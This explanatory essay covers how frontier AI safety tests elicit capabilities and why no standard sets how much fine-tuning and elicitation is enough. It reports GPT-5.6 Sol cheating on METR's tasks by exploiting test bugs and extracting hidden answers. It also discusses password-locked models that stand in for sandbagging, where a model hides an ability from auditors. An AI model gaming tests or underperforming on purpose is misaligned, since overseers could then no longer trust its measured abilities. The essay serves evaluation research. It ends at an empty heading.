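# Why frontier AI safety tests have no agreed standard for fine-tuning and elicitation

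## Elicitation and why a safety test depends on it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving serious help with a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests before release, and a few government bodies and nonprofits run their own. Some tests are sets of questions on topics such as laboratory technique. Others are practical tasks, such as "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to get into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of text. Testers also have specialists probe a model by hand, and they compare people who work with the model against people who have only a search engine. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by the UK's AI Security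 Institute (AISI), covers all four methods. AISI is a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023.

In the simplest case, the developer fixes a threshold before the test. A model that scores above it needs stronger safeguards or stays unreleased. If the model scores below it, the developer argues that the dangerous ability is absent and that release is acceptable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, examine this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is generally pessimistic about the field's methods.) Safety cases often rely on the premise that a model that does not show an ability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. Barnett and Thiergart think this premise is weak, because a model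 that fails a test may still have an ability that the testers' methods did not elicit. A successful test proves that the model has at least the ability it showed, so a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. To decide on release, developers need something closer to an upper bound.

Capability elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a trained model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score it would have reached with more or better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because even after further effort raises the score, a better method may still exist.

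### The forms of elicitation, roughly in order of effort

The tester starts with prompting, which means rewording the task, adding a few solved examples, or asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. This brings out knowledge that the model does not use when asked a bare question. But a prompted model still only writes text, so it cannot run a program it has written to check whether it works.

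Tools remove that limit. With a command line, a code interpreter or a web browser, the model can act, see the result and correct itself. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it memory and repeated attempts as well as tools, so that it can keep working on a task with many steps. Scaffolding can improve results dramatically. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error). With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

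A scaffold can also lower a model's performance. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple scaffold on the same model. So a developer can truthfully report using a scaffold and still have missed a good part of the model's ability.

Repeated attempts reveal what a model can do only some of the time. If a model solves a task one time in ten, a single trial will probably record a failure, but the chance of at least one success in twelve independent trials is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Testers call this measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Whether it is a fair measure depends on the threat model, which describes who might misuse the model and what skill, money, data and access they would have. *Dynamic Risk Assessments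 for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations. An attacker who takes apart a program on their own machine can retry as often as they like and knows at once when they have succeeded. An attacker at a login page that locks after a few failures may get only one try. I think, on general grounds only, that a novice at a laboratory bench is also poorly placed to benefit from repeated attempts, since a wrong protocol may look just like a right one.

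Giving a model more computation means letting each attempt run longer. Testers measure this in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and an attempt stops when it reaches its token limit. A model that needs twelve million tokens to finish a task scores zero under a limit of ten million, no matter how many attempts the tester allows.

All of these methods leave the model's refusals in place. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a declined task counts as a failed one even if the model could have done it. A helpful-only model is a version trained without refusals, or with them removed. A test with safeguards measures what a user can get from the product as it stands, while a test without them measures what the model could do for someone who gets past them or steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Google DeepMind's *An Approach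 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends testing without safeguards for anyone who wants an upper bound on risk. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (dated December 2025 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025) supports this recommendation, because it describes vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system the institute tested. Somebody will probably get round a model's refusals, so a low score caused by them doesn't show that the model is incapable of the task.

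Task-specific fine-tuning is further training on tasks like those in the test. Removing refusals reveals only what the model can already do unaided. Fine-tuning can also bring out a skill whose parts the model has but does not combine on its own, and it can take surprisingly little data. Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful runs by an open model on practice tasks, trained the model on them, and found that it improved on tasks it had not seen. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fine-tuning raised the success rate of a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 2.0% to 7.7% on a set of university-level hacking challenges.

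Fine-tuning raises two difficulties that a prompt does not. First, if the training tasks overlap with the test tasks, the model may learn the answers, and its score will then overstate its ability. AISI guards against this with the standard machine learning practice of improving methods on a development set and taking the final score on a separate test set. Second, more training does not always bring out more ability. When Wei and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over the data instead of five, it did better on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but its answers grew more alike and it gained less from repeated attempts. Testers therefore cannot assume that combining every method will show a model's maximum ability.

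### One model, three results

Suppose a developer has 100 cyber tasks and decides that a model which solves 50 or more needs extra safeguards before release. Testers give a new model a careful prompt and it solves 20. They add tools and it solves 38. They then fine-tune it on a separate development set, and it solves 56 of the same 100 tasks. Only the third procedure shows that the model needs extra safeguards, although the tasks, the threshold and the model the developer wants to release are the same in all three.

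The test alone cannot determine which score counts, because that depends on the threat model. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the result is arguably a different model. If nobody outside the company can train the model, the developer can reasonably argue that 38 is the relevant score. That argument is much weaker if the company will publish the weights or sell fine-tuning as a service, or if a thief could take the weights.

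A tester who stopped at prompting would leave an elicitation gap of at least 36 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a score near 56% is about five points, which is small compared with that gap but large enough that 56 is not comfortably above 50. METR suggests a safety margin to allow for abilities that later work might unlock, but the developer needs an estimate of the gap to choose the margin's size. The model with tools still passes if a ten-point margin lowers the threshold from 50 to 40, but fails if a fifteen-point margin lowers it to 35.

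### How large the gap is

According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The source is almost certainly *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a December 2023 paper by Davidson, Denain and colleagues that has the same two numbers in its abstract.

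Davidson and colleagues measure gains on very different benchmarks in a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". They add a technique such as tool use to a model trained with compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would have needed to reach the same score. The gain is the ratio C′/C. Toolformer, for example, has under seven billion parameters and was fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and calendar questions. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions is above 20. The tools made no significant difference on translation, so the gain there is 1.

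The AISI sentence makes the result look tidier than it is. Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques gained *more than* fivefold and some *more than* twentyfold, with a few estimates in the thousands. They calculated these figures from other people's papers, sometimes with only two data points, rather than running experiments, and they disclaim high confidence in any single estimate. They also warn that the original benchmarks may overstate the gains. The models date from the GPT-3 and early GPT-4 years, and the gains from step-by-step prompting shrank when the team re-estimated them on newer models. These results are good evidence that the gap was often large in 2023, but weak evidence about its size on a biology test today. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training, which may matter more for safety because many people besides the developer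 could afford it.

In March 2024, METR measured how much training and elicitation improved GPT-4's performance on 195 fairly easy computer and reasoning tasks. GPT-4 solved 5% of them after its initial training, before OpenAI had taught it to follow instructions, and 30% after OpenAI's further training. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR read this as tentative evidence that a competently trained model's performance is hard to improve much further. However, METR had only limited access for fine-tuning, and the tasks were not dangerous.

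The 2025 results are less reassuring. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of under $36, and tested five ways to improve an open model. The model began at 58% on 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students. The best method, letting the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, raised that score by more than 40%, which works out to above 81%. The comparison is somewhat generous because the baseline allowed one attempt, while the improved score counts any success over several, so the gain applies only where an attacker can retry. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened two hacking competitions to AI teams. For $7,500 in prizes, outsiders brought AI systems into the top 5% of one competition and the top 10% of the other. Petrov and Volkov also say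 that some earlier evaluations "dramatically underestimated" what models could do.

By 2026 much of the measured gap came from the token limit. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, was around 22%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. In longer simulated attacks that AISI ran that April, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget it tried. Yet AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its main cyber trend in May. A fixed limit is sensible for comparing models over time, and the newest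 models solved nearly all of the longest tasks within it, but it could greatly understate what an older or weaker model can do.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a rough exchange rate between training and run-time compute, in which a tenfold saving in training requires about 25 times more computation at run time. At that rate, ten times the token budget is worth about five times the training compute, the lower of the two numbers from 2023. The same analysis shows diminishing returns and eventual plateaus, so the rate can't be extended indefinitely.

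A commenter under the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the elicitation gap has narrowed or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by reward) on many practical tasks. This brings out much of a model's easily reached ability before anyone tests it. AISI's scaffold data partly fit this argument. On a software benchmark, the best outside scaffolds beat a minimal one by almost 40% in late 2024, and the two have since shown signs of converging, though AISI notes that the benchmark may just have become too easy. The argument is strongest for coding, where training rewards success, and weaker for tasks that developers train models to refuse. The commenter also grants that messy tasks with no clear check on success may still be under-elicited. There is much less evidence about fine-tuning frontier models. AISI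 concedes that it may underestimate the full ability of the models it tests, partly because it often lacks the access to fine-tune them.

### From guidance to a standard

Several kinds of rules bear on how hard a developer should try to elicit a model's abilities, and they differ in how binding they are. Guidance, such as METR's guidelines and AISI's checklist, is advice that a company can disregard without breaking a commitment. A voluntary promise is a commitment that a company makes on its own and can rewrite. It usually appears in the company's safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A code of practice, such as the European Union's, is a common set of commitments that companies may choose to sign. A law binds companies whether they agree or not, though it may leave the technical detail open. A standard is a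 published and versioned set of requirements that an outsider can use to judge whether a test conforms. A law can require companies to meet a standard only if one exists.

OpenAI's promise is demanding, but it does not set a standard. Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with "the best presently-available scaffolds", and to fine-tune where attackers would have that access, for instance if it will release the weights. The company treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But these commitments include no test for which scaffold is best and no amount of fine-tuning that would be enough. In the invented example, a company that kept its weights private could stop at 38 and plausibly claim to have kept such a promise.

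Google DeepMind aims to match the effort "a motivated bad actor" would make, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort "remains an open question". AISI says current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, and it wants shared practices across the field. So there is wide agreement that elicitation should be strong, but no generally agreed text defines how much is enough. Such a rule would specify, for a given threat model, which forms of elicitation a tester must use, and with how much data, computation and skilled labour, before a score below the threshold counts as evidence that the ability is absent.

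Wei and colleagues propose part of such a rule. They say testers should raise the number of attempts and the length of each run until the score stops rising, and should show that it has stopped. An outsider could check that from a graph. But reaching that point would be expensive for models that are still improving at 100 million tokens, and a score that has stopped rising under one method might be higher under another. In their experiments, rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than repeating the same prompt.

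Academic evaluations often don't even disclose how the model was elicited. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist. With such a checklist, a reader could see that a tester had given the model tools but never tried fine-tuning it, but would still need a separate standard to judge whether that was enough.

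## METR's written procedure and its own tests

METR made an early attempt to write down how much elicitation is enough. In March 2024 it published elicitation guidelines and an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. METR labelled the collection version 0.1 and warned readers to expect bugs and mistakes. It published anyway because testers had few concrete proposals they could run. METR wrote the guidelines for autonomous work such as software engineering and hacking, but thinks substantial parts of them would suit other dangers too.

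METR wants the final score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, since other people may fine-tune it or find better prompts and tools. METR also considers that the developer could have tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder.

Making every plausible improvement would be expensive, so the tester does a moderate amount of elicitation and then judges which of the remaining failures a little more work would fix. The final score therefore includes a guess about elicitation that nobody has done, and most of the tester's discretion lies in that guess.

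### The procedure, step by step

The tester first fine-tunes the model. METR asks for "at least basic" training in following instructions, using tools and general agency (pursuing a goal over many steps). The model also gets the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A new model should not do noticeably worse than the previous generation at simple things such as sticking to a tool's format. If the tester has several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds, the best-performing one counts.

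METR does not specify how much training counts as "basic", so a developer who trained on fifty examples and one who trained on fifty thousand could both claim to have done this step.

The tester then runs the model on the development set, finds the most important causes of failure, fixes them and runs the model again. How to treat a failure depends on its class.

| Class | What it is | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
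|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug fix, a little training or a small scaffold change removes it, and the same fix works on nearly any task | The model refuses, or the agent program cuts off part of the instructions | Fix or patch every one | Fix it and re-run, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Try in good faith to train or scaffold it away | Leave it as a failure |
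| Trade-off | It has an easy fix for this task, but the fix may do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the main ones, or decide to patch them here and on the test set | Patch it if that was the decision, otherwise leave it |

METR gives some signs that a failure is spurious and comes from the model's habits. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot and correct it, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates a task's difficulty has a spurious problem, but if it errs both ways, the problem is probably real. These failures include refusals, crashes, false claims of inability, not knowing today's date, and "laziness", where the model does part of the job and suggests that somebody else finish it.

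Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a trade-off. Two careful reviewers could read the same transcript (the record of everything the model did in a run) and disagree about which of these had happened, so the score would depend on the reviewer.

Before the tester may stop working on the development set, they must fix or patch every spurious failure. They must also either address all the major types of failure, or address the top five causes and find that new types keep appearing. The limit of five keeps the work finite. But the rule sets no condition on the score, so a tester can stop while the model is still improving. Wei and colleagues' proposal would not allow that, because testers would continue until the score stops rising.

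The tester then runs the model on the test set, correcting the spurious failures and leaving the rest. An outside reviewer can check the work from the transcripts alone. Every run marked as failed needs a summary of what went wrong, and the tester must have a permitted reason for leaving the failure in place, such as having tried and failed to fix it on the development set. METR later reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The UK institute AISI gives its own reasons for reading transcripts in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which says that a pass rate doesn't show how the model solved a task, and that software bugs and under-elicitation also limit what a tester can learn from it.

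METR also lists warning signs. Scores that vary widely across repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, may mean that something is wrong with the task or the elicitation, as may low success on easy tasks. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the tester has fitted the scaffold or the training too closely to the development tasks. If the score falls after researchers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

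METR is stricter about discarding successes than about correcting failures. Testers who think a model has memorised a solution must collect specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotation, before dropping the task. A surprisingly high score is not enough. This makes sense if the main worry is a developer who wants a low score.

Next, the tester runs the entire procedure on a reference model whose abilities are already known, such as GPT-4, and checks that the score is close to what they would expect. METR did not set a numerical margin for this check, but intended to add one after a full trial. It also suggests an optional check on a model trained to perform below its ability unless given a password.

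Finally, the tester writes a report and declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. They also declare that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR does not ask them to rule out that someone who tried a hundred strategies would find one that works. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score, and someone compares the projected performance with the model's actual performance.

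The declaration about easy improvements depends on what the tester knows. An inexperienced team knows few ways to improve a model, so it can sign the declaration honestly.

### Forty runs

Suppose a tester runs a model once on each of 40 test tasks. The model completes 10, fails 12 because of refusals or bugs, and fails the other 18 for reasons the tester judges to be real. Its score is 10/40, or 25%. If the tester counts the 12 failures from refusals or bugs as successes, which METR allows, the score rises to 22/40, or 55%, enough to cross a 50% threshold.

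The guidelines also allow the tester to fix each refusal or bug and repeat the task. If the model then completes 5 of the 12, its score is 15/40, or 37.5%, which is below the line again. So two testers could follow the guidelines exactly, with the same model and tasks, and reach opposite decisions.

Neither would be acting in bad faith. Counting the runs as successes is cautious and takes little work, since nobody has to repair anything, but it assumes that a model which refused a task could have done it. Repeating the tasks gives a better estimate but takes more work. A developer has an obvious reason to do that work if its model is near a threshold, but can skip it if the model is far below.

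Trade-off failures widen the range further. Suppose the tester decides that 6 of the 18 remaining failures are trade-offs of a kind they had already chosen to patch on the development set. If they count those as successes too, the score is 28/40, or 70%. To make scores comparable, a standard would have to specify one treatment for each class of failure, or require testers to publish the score under every treatment it permits.

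### Money, time and statistical confidence

METR designed the companion protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and around a month. Elsewhere in the document, it gives a figure of under $2 million. It reasons that ten such evaluations a year would cost $20 million, and that expenses above that level might start to matter to the smallest frontier developers. It considers a month a reasonable time to delay a release.

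These limits come mainly from what a company could tolerate, and METR describes the guidelines as a balance between practicality and the risk of massive underestimates. It argues that if a developer's team can't elicit much greater ability in a month, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will manage it without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make the improvement easy.

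For each task, the model's computation budget should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the job. Unlike a flat token limit, this budget grows with the task. If an engineer earns $50 an hour and a task takes eight hours, the labour costs $400, so the model gets at least $800. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, that buys 80 million tokens. A two-minute task would get about $3, or some 330,000 tokens.

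METR chose a budget of twice the labour cost partly because agents in 2024 made poor use of much larger budgets. AISI's finding that newer models were still improving at 100 million tokens weakens that reason. METR also acknowledges that success at well above human cost could still be concerning. The rule fits a threat model in which the AI has to compete economically with human workers, but it is probably a poor fit for one in which the attacker is a government willing to pay twenty times the labour cost.

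In the protocol's example of a statistical rule, if a safety argument depends on the model being below a threshold, the whole 95% confidence interval should lie below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the tester either repeats all the tasks until the interval excludes it, with a correction for stopping early, or treats the model as above the threshold. For the model that solved 15 of 40 tasks, a simple calculation gives 37.5% plus or minus 15 points. The top of that interval is 52.5%, so the tester can't yet claim that the model is below 50%.

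The uncorrected score of 25% gives an interval from about 12% to 38%, which would pass comfortably. The confidence rule accounts for random variation between runs but not for weak elicitation. If a model keeps refusing, more runs would narrow the interval without correcting the score.

METR's example of an overall score makes the effect of such errors easier to see. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with level 0 covering one to four minutes, level 1 four to sixteen, and so on, each level four times as long as the one before. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages. If the sum is S, the model's "horizon" is

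H = 4^S / 60 hours.

In one of METR's examples, a model has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero above them. The sum is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. Because 4^0.5 is 2, adding 0.5 to the sum doubles the horizon. Spurious failures that lower the success rate by 25 percentage points on each of two levels would halve the horizon.

METR offered one "very conservative" bound on this scale, a horizon of one hour. If a model's horizon is shorter, METR thinks it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or scaling it up fourfold, carries more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A model with a sum of 2.7 has a horizon of 42 minutes, which is below the bound. If the tester then finds that refusals had lowered the sum by 0.3, correcting for them raises the horizon to 64 minutes, above the bound.

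The score is the average success rate over repeated runs, whereas pass@k would count a task as solved if any one of k attempts succeeded. METR chose the average because its tasks are mostly routine steps, and an autonomous system would have to complete dozens of them in sequence. A model that succeeds at each step one time in ten will almost never complete the sequence. For a task such as building a bioweapon, where a single success matters, METR suggests giving the model about ten times the budget and letting it divide this among its attempts. The protocol is not meant to cover models that give dangerous advice to people, so a low score provides no reassurance about that risk.

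### What testers have done since

METR wrote that it had not yet conducted a full evaluation by this method, nor confirmed by experiment that the classes of failure are natural clusters. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The document still included this caveat in August 2026, though METR may just not have updated it. There is little sign that anybody has run the whole procedure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fourteen reports on models since the procedure came out, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and none is known to have followed every step.

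The GPT-4o report comes closest. METR ran the model ten times on each of 77 tasks, and trained annotators identified the most important mistake in 152 of the failed runs. METR classed 68 of these mistakes as real, 6 as trade-offs and 78, just over half, as spurious, meaning that they looked fixable by methods that would carry over to other tasks.

METR also tested whether such fixes make failed runs succeed. It took ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. It rewound each run to the mistake, sampled several possible next actions, and continued from the first one that did not repeat the error. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the model repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens.

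Repetitive behaviour is on METR's list of spurious failures. A tester following the guidelines would also have to correct those three runs, and could count them as successes, for a total of seven out of ten. A tester who counted the original mistakes as successes would have recorded ten. The experiment is tiny, and METR chose a type of mistake it expected to be easy to fix, but the result suggests that counting spurious failures as successes can overstate a model's performance by a good deal.

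METR described its elicitation in this exercise as limited. It used one simple scaffold for all the models it compared, and thought better scaffolding and fine-tuning could plausibly remove many of the mistakes. But it said it knew of no way to raise performance substantially with a few hours' work, which is a narrower assurance than the declaration in its guidelines.

METR reviewed Amazon's tests of its Nova Premier model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that METR read full transcripts for six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and rescored the model's work by hand. Every solution was broken or clearly worse than the reference solution. METR judged that better prompts or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion that the model was below Amazon's threshold. However, policy filters had been running during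 the trials, and METR recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off. Under METR's own guidelines, a tester would have dealt with refusals before relying on the score. The model seems to have been so far below the threshold that the filters probably made no difference to the conclusion.

For GPT-5, METR relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Spurious failures may matter less for a model like GPT-5 than they did for GPT-4o. A comment in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* puts GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes, or 161 minutes without the spurious failures, a gain of about 18%. That estimate comes from a single comment and covers only the failures that METR identified.

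METR has moved towards assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR plans to repeat such assessments periodically instead of tying them to model releases. It also wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to an assessor. This kind of access could help testers a great deal, but the report does not supply the missing rule on elicitation effort.

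### Ten days with o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first publicly available model trained to reason at length before answering. METR had about ten days to test it before release and could not confidently set an upper bound on its abilities. The model's reasoning and planning looked strong. A few days' work on the scaffold had raised its performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

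Under the guidelines, this evaluation was unfinished. The tester is supposed to deal with all spurious failures before stopping, then declare that they know of no easy way to make the model much better. METR could hardly have declared that, because a small effort had just produced a large gain. It reported the problem openly, as a tester should, and OpenAI still released the model.

Ten days is about a third of the month in METR's protocol. The shortage seems to have continued with the full o1 model later that year, since *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) notes that METR had far fewer resources for testing o1 before release than the protocol indicated. For o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested the models in a relatively short time, with only simple scaffolds,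 and that it expected more elicitation to raise the scores.

How much ability METR missed in o1-preview is uncertain. A high rate of spurious failures does not mean that another week's work would fix them all. One member of METR's team estimated, from experience with earlier models, that about half of the failures METR classes as spurious can be fixed with a little effort. If every repaired run succeeded, the model in the 40-run example would score 16/40, or 40%, instead of 55%.

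A standard would have to set a minimum period of access, and probably conditions too. Ten days with documentation and a helpful-only model may be more useful than a month without them, because testers who have to work out a new model's tool format lose time to failures the developer could have prevented. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a set-up guide for OpenAI's agent software and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual restrictions.

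A standard would also need a default verdict for when a tester runs out of time. METR's protocol has one for statistical noise: if the tester stops while the interval still includes the threshold, the model counts as above it. There is no equivalent rule for failures that still look fixable on the last day. Such a rule could require the developer to treat the model as above the threshold, apply a larger safety margin, or grant more time. Without one, failing to set an upper bound has the same effect on a release as finding nothing dangerous.

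METR has since reached firmer conclusions. In November 2025 it estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and considered the model a low-risk improvement. But this conclusion relied heavily on the model's similarity to GPT-5, which METR had already examined. METR saw no changes in the new model's design or training incentives that were critical to the risk. A developer can't make that argument for a model that works in a new way, as o1-preview did.

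### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's current headline measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

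GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On METR's standard scaffold, its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated.

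The measured horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top figure is about 24 times the bottom one, and an invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on seven. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 90% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the rate is 67%, but it rests on only three runs. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. A 20% rate on the long tasks puts the horizon among the shorter tasks, and a 90% rate puts it beyond the longest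 tasks in the test. The interval in the middle row is huge, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The conclusion may well be correct, but an outsider can't check it from METR's own test.

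More elicitation would not have settled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. METR had reason to think that further work would raise o1-preview's score, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it had the transcripts and could not determine what score they amounted to. The two problems overlap somewhat, because METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But a rule on fine-tuning, tools or tokens would not have eliminated any of the three numbers.

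The right way to score a run in which the model cheats depends on what the tester wants to know. Cheating on a programming task doesn't show whether the model can write the program, so counting the run as a failure may understate its programming ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. If the threat model concerns hacking, though, breaking into the scoring system is fairly direct evidence of the ability in question, and recording the run only as a failed programming task would discard that evidence.

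A standard would therefore have to define cheating and decide how to handle it before the test begins, separately for each threat model. Otherwise a developer could choose among 11, 71 and 270 hours after seeing them. METR's 2024 guidelines include an option missing from the table: if a bug makes a task differ from its specification, the tester may repair the task and run it again. That would replace a disputed run with an honest success or failure. It would also take more of the tester's limited time, and a model this good at finding loopholes might well find another.

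## Experiments with models that hide an ability

Nobody can say how much ability METR missed in o1-preview, because nobody knows the best that model could do. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models that do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. Testers without the password try to recover the ability, and the researchers compare the resulting score with the model's score when it is given the password.

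A convenient grade is the share of the gap that the testers close:

share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

If a model scores 30% without the password and 70% with it, and testers raise the lower score to 60%, they have recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%. This share can exceed 100% because further training may teach the model something new as well as recover what it could already do.

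These models stand in for ones that sandbag, meaning they perform below their ability on a test. Repeating a test averages out bad luck, but if the model is sandbagging, it only makes the tester more confident in a score that is too low. A company could train a model to look weak to auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. Sandbagging could also happen by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow method may only hide it. A more speculative worry is that a capable model will underperform strategically even though no one trained it to.

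### How many examples fine-tuning needs

Greenblatt and colleagues worked mainly with open models of about seven billion parameters. They trained each one to imitate a strong model when the password was present and a much weaker one, usually Pythia-1B, when it was absent. The locked abilities were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct worked answers, called demonstrations, and tested them on problems kept out of the training data.

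On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, as long as the model was trained on it many times. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the score stayed below the password score however many the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On explaining code mistakes, even using the reference answers as demonstrations left the score well short, but using the strong model's own answers nearly closed the gap, so the shortfall came from the demonstrations rather than the lock. This would seriously limit tests of a model that does a dangerous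 task better than any available expert, because nobody could write good enough demonstrations.

Testers who cannot write good answers but can recognise them may use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the team sampled 640 answers, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated the process fifty times. This recovered most of the hidden ability on two of the tasks. It did badly on maths, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer for training to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) also concludes that testers can't assume this kind of elicitation will work on sufficiently capable models. In its experiments, however, fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly restored the hidden ability.

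### Locks that fine-tuning did not open

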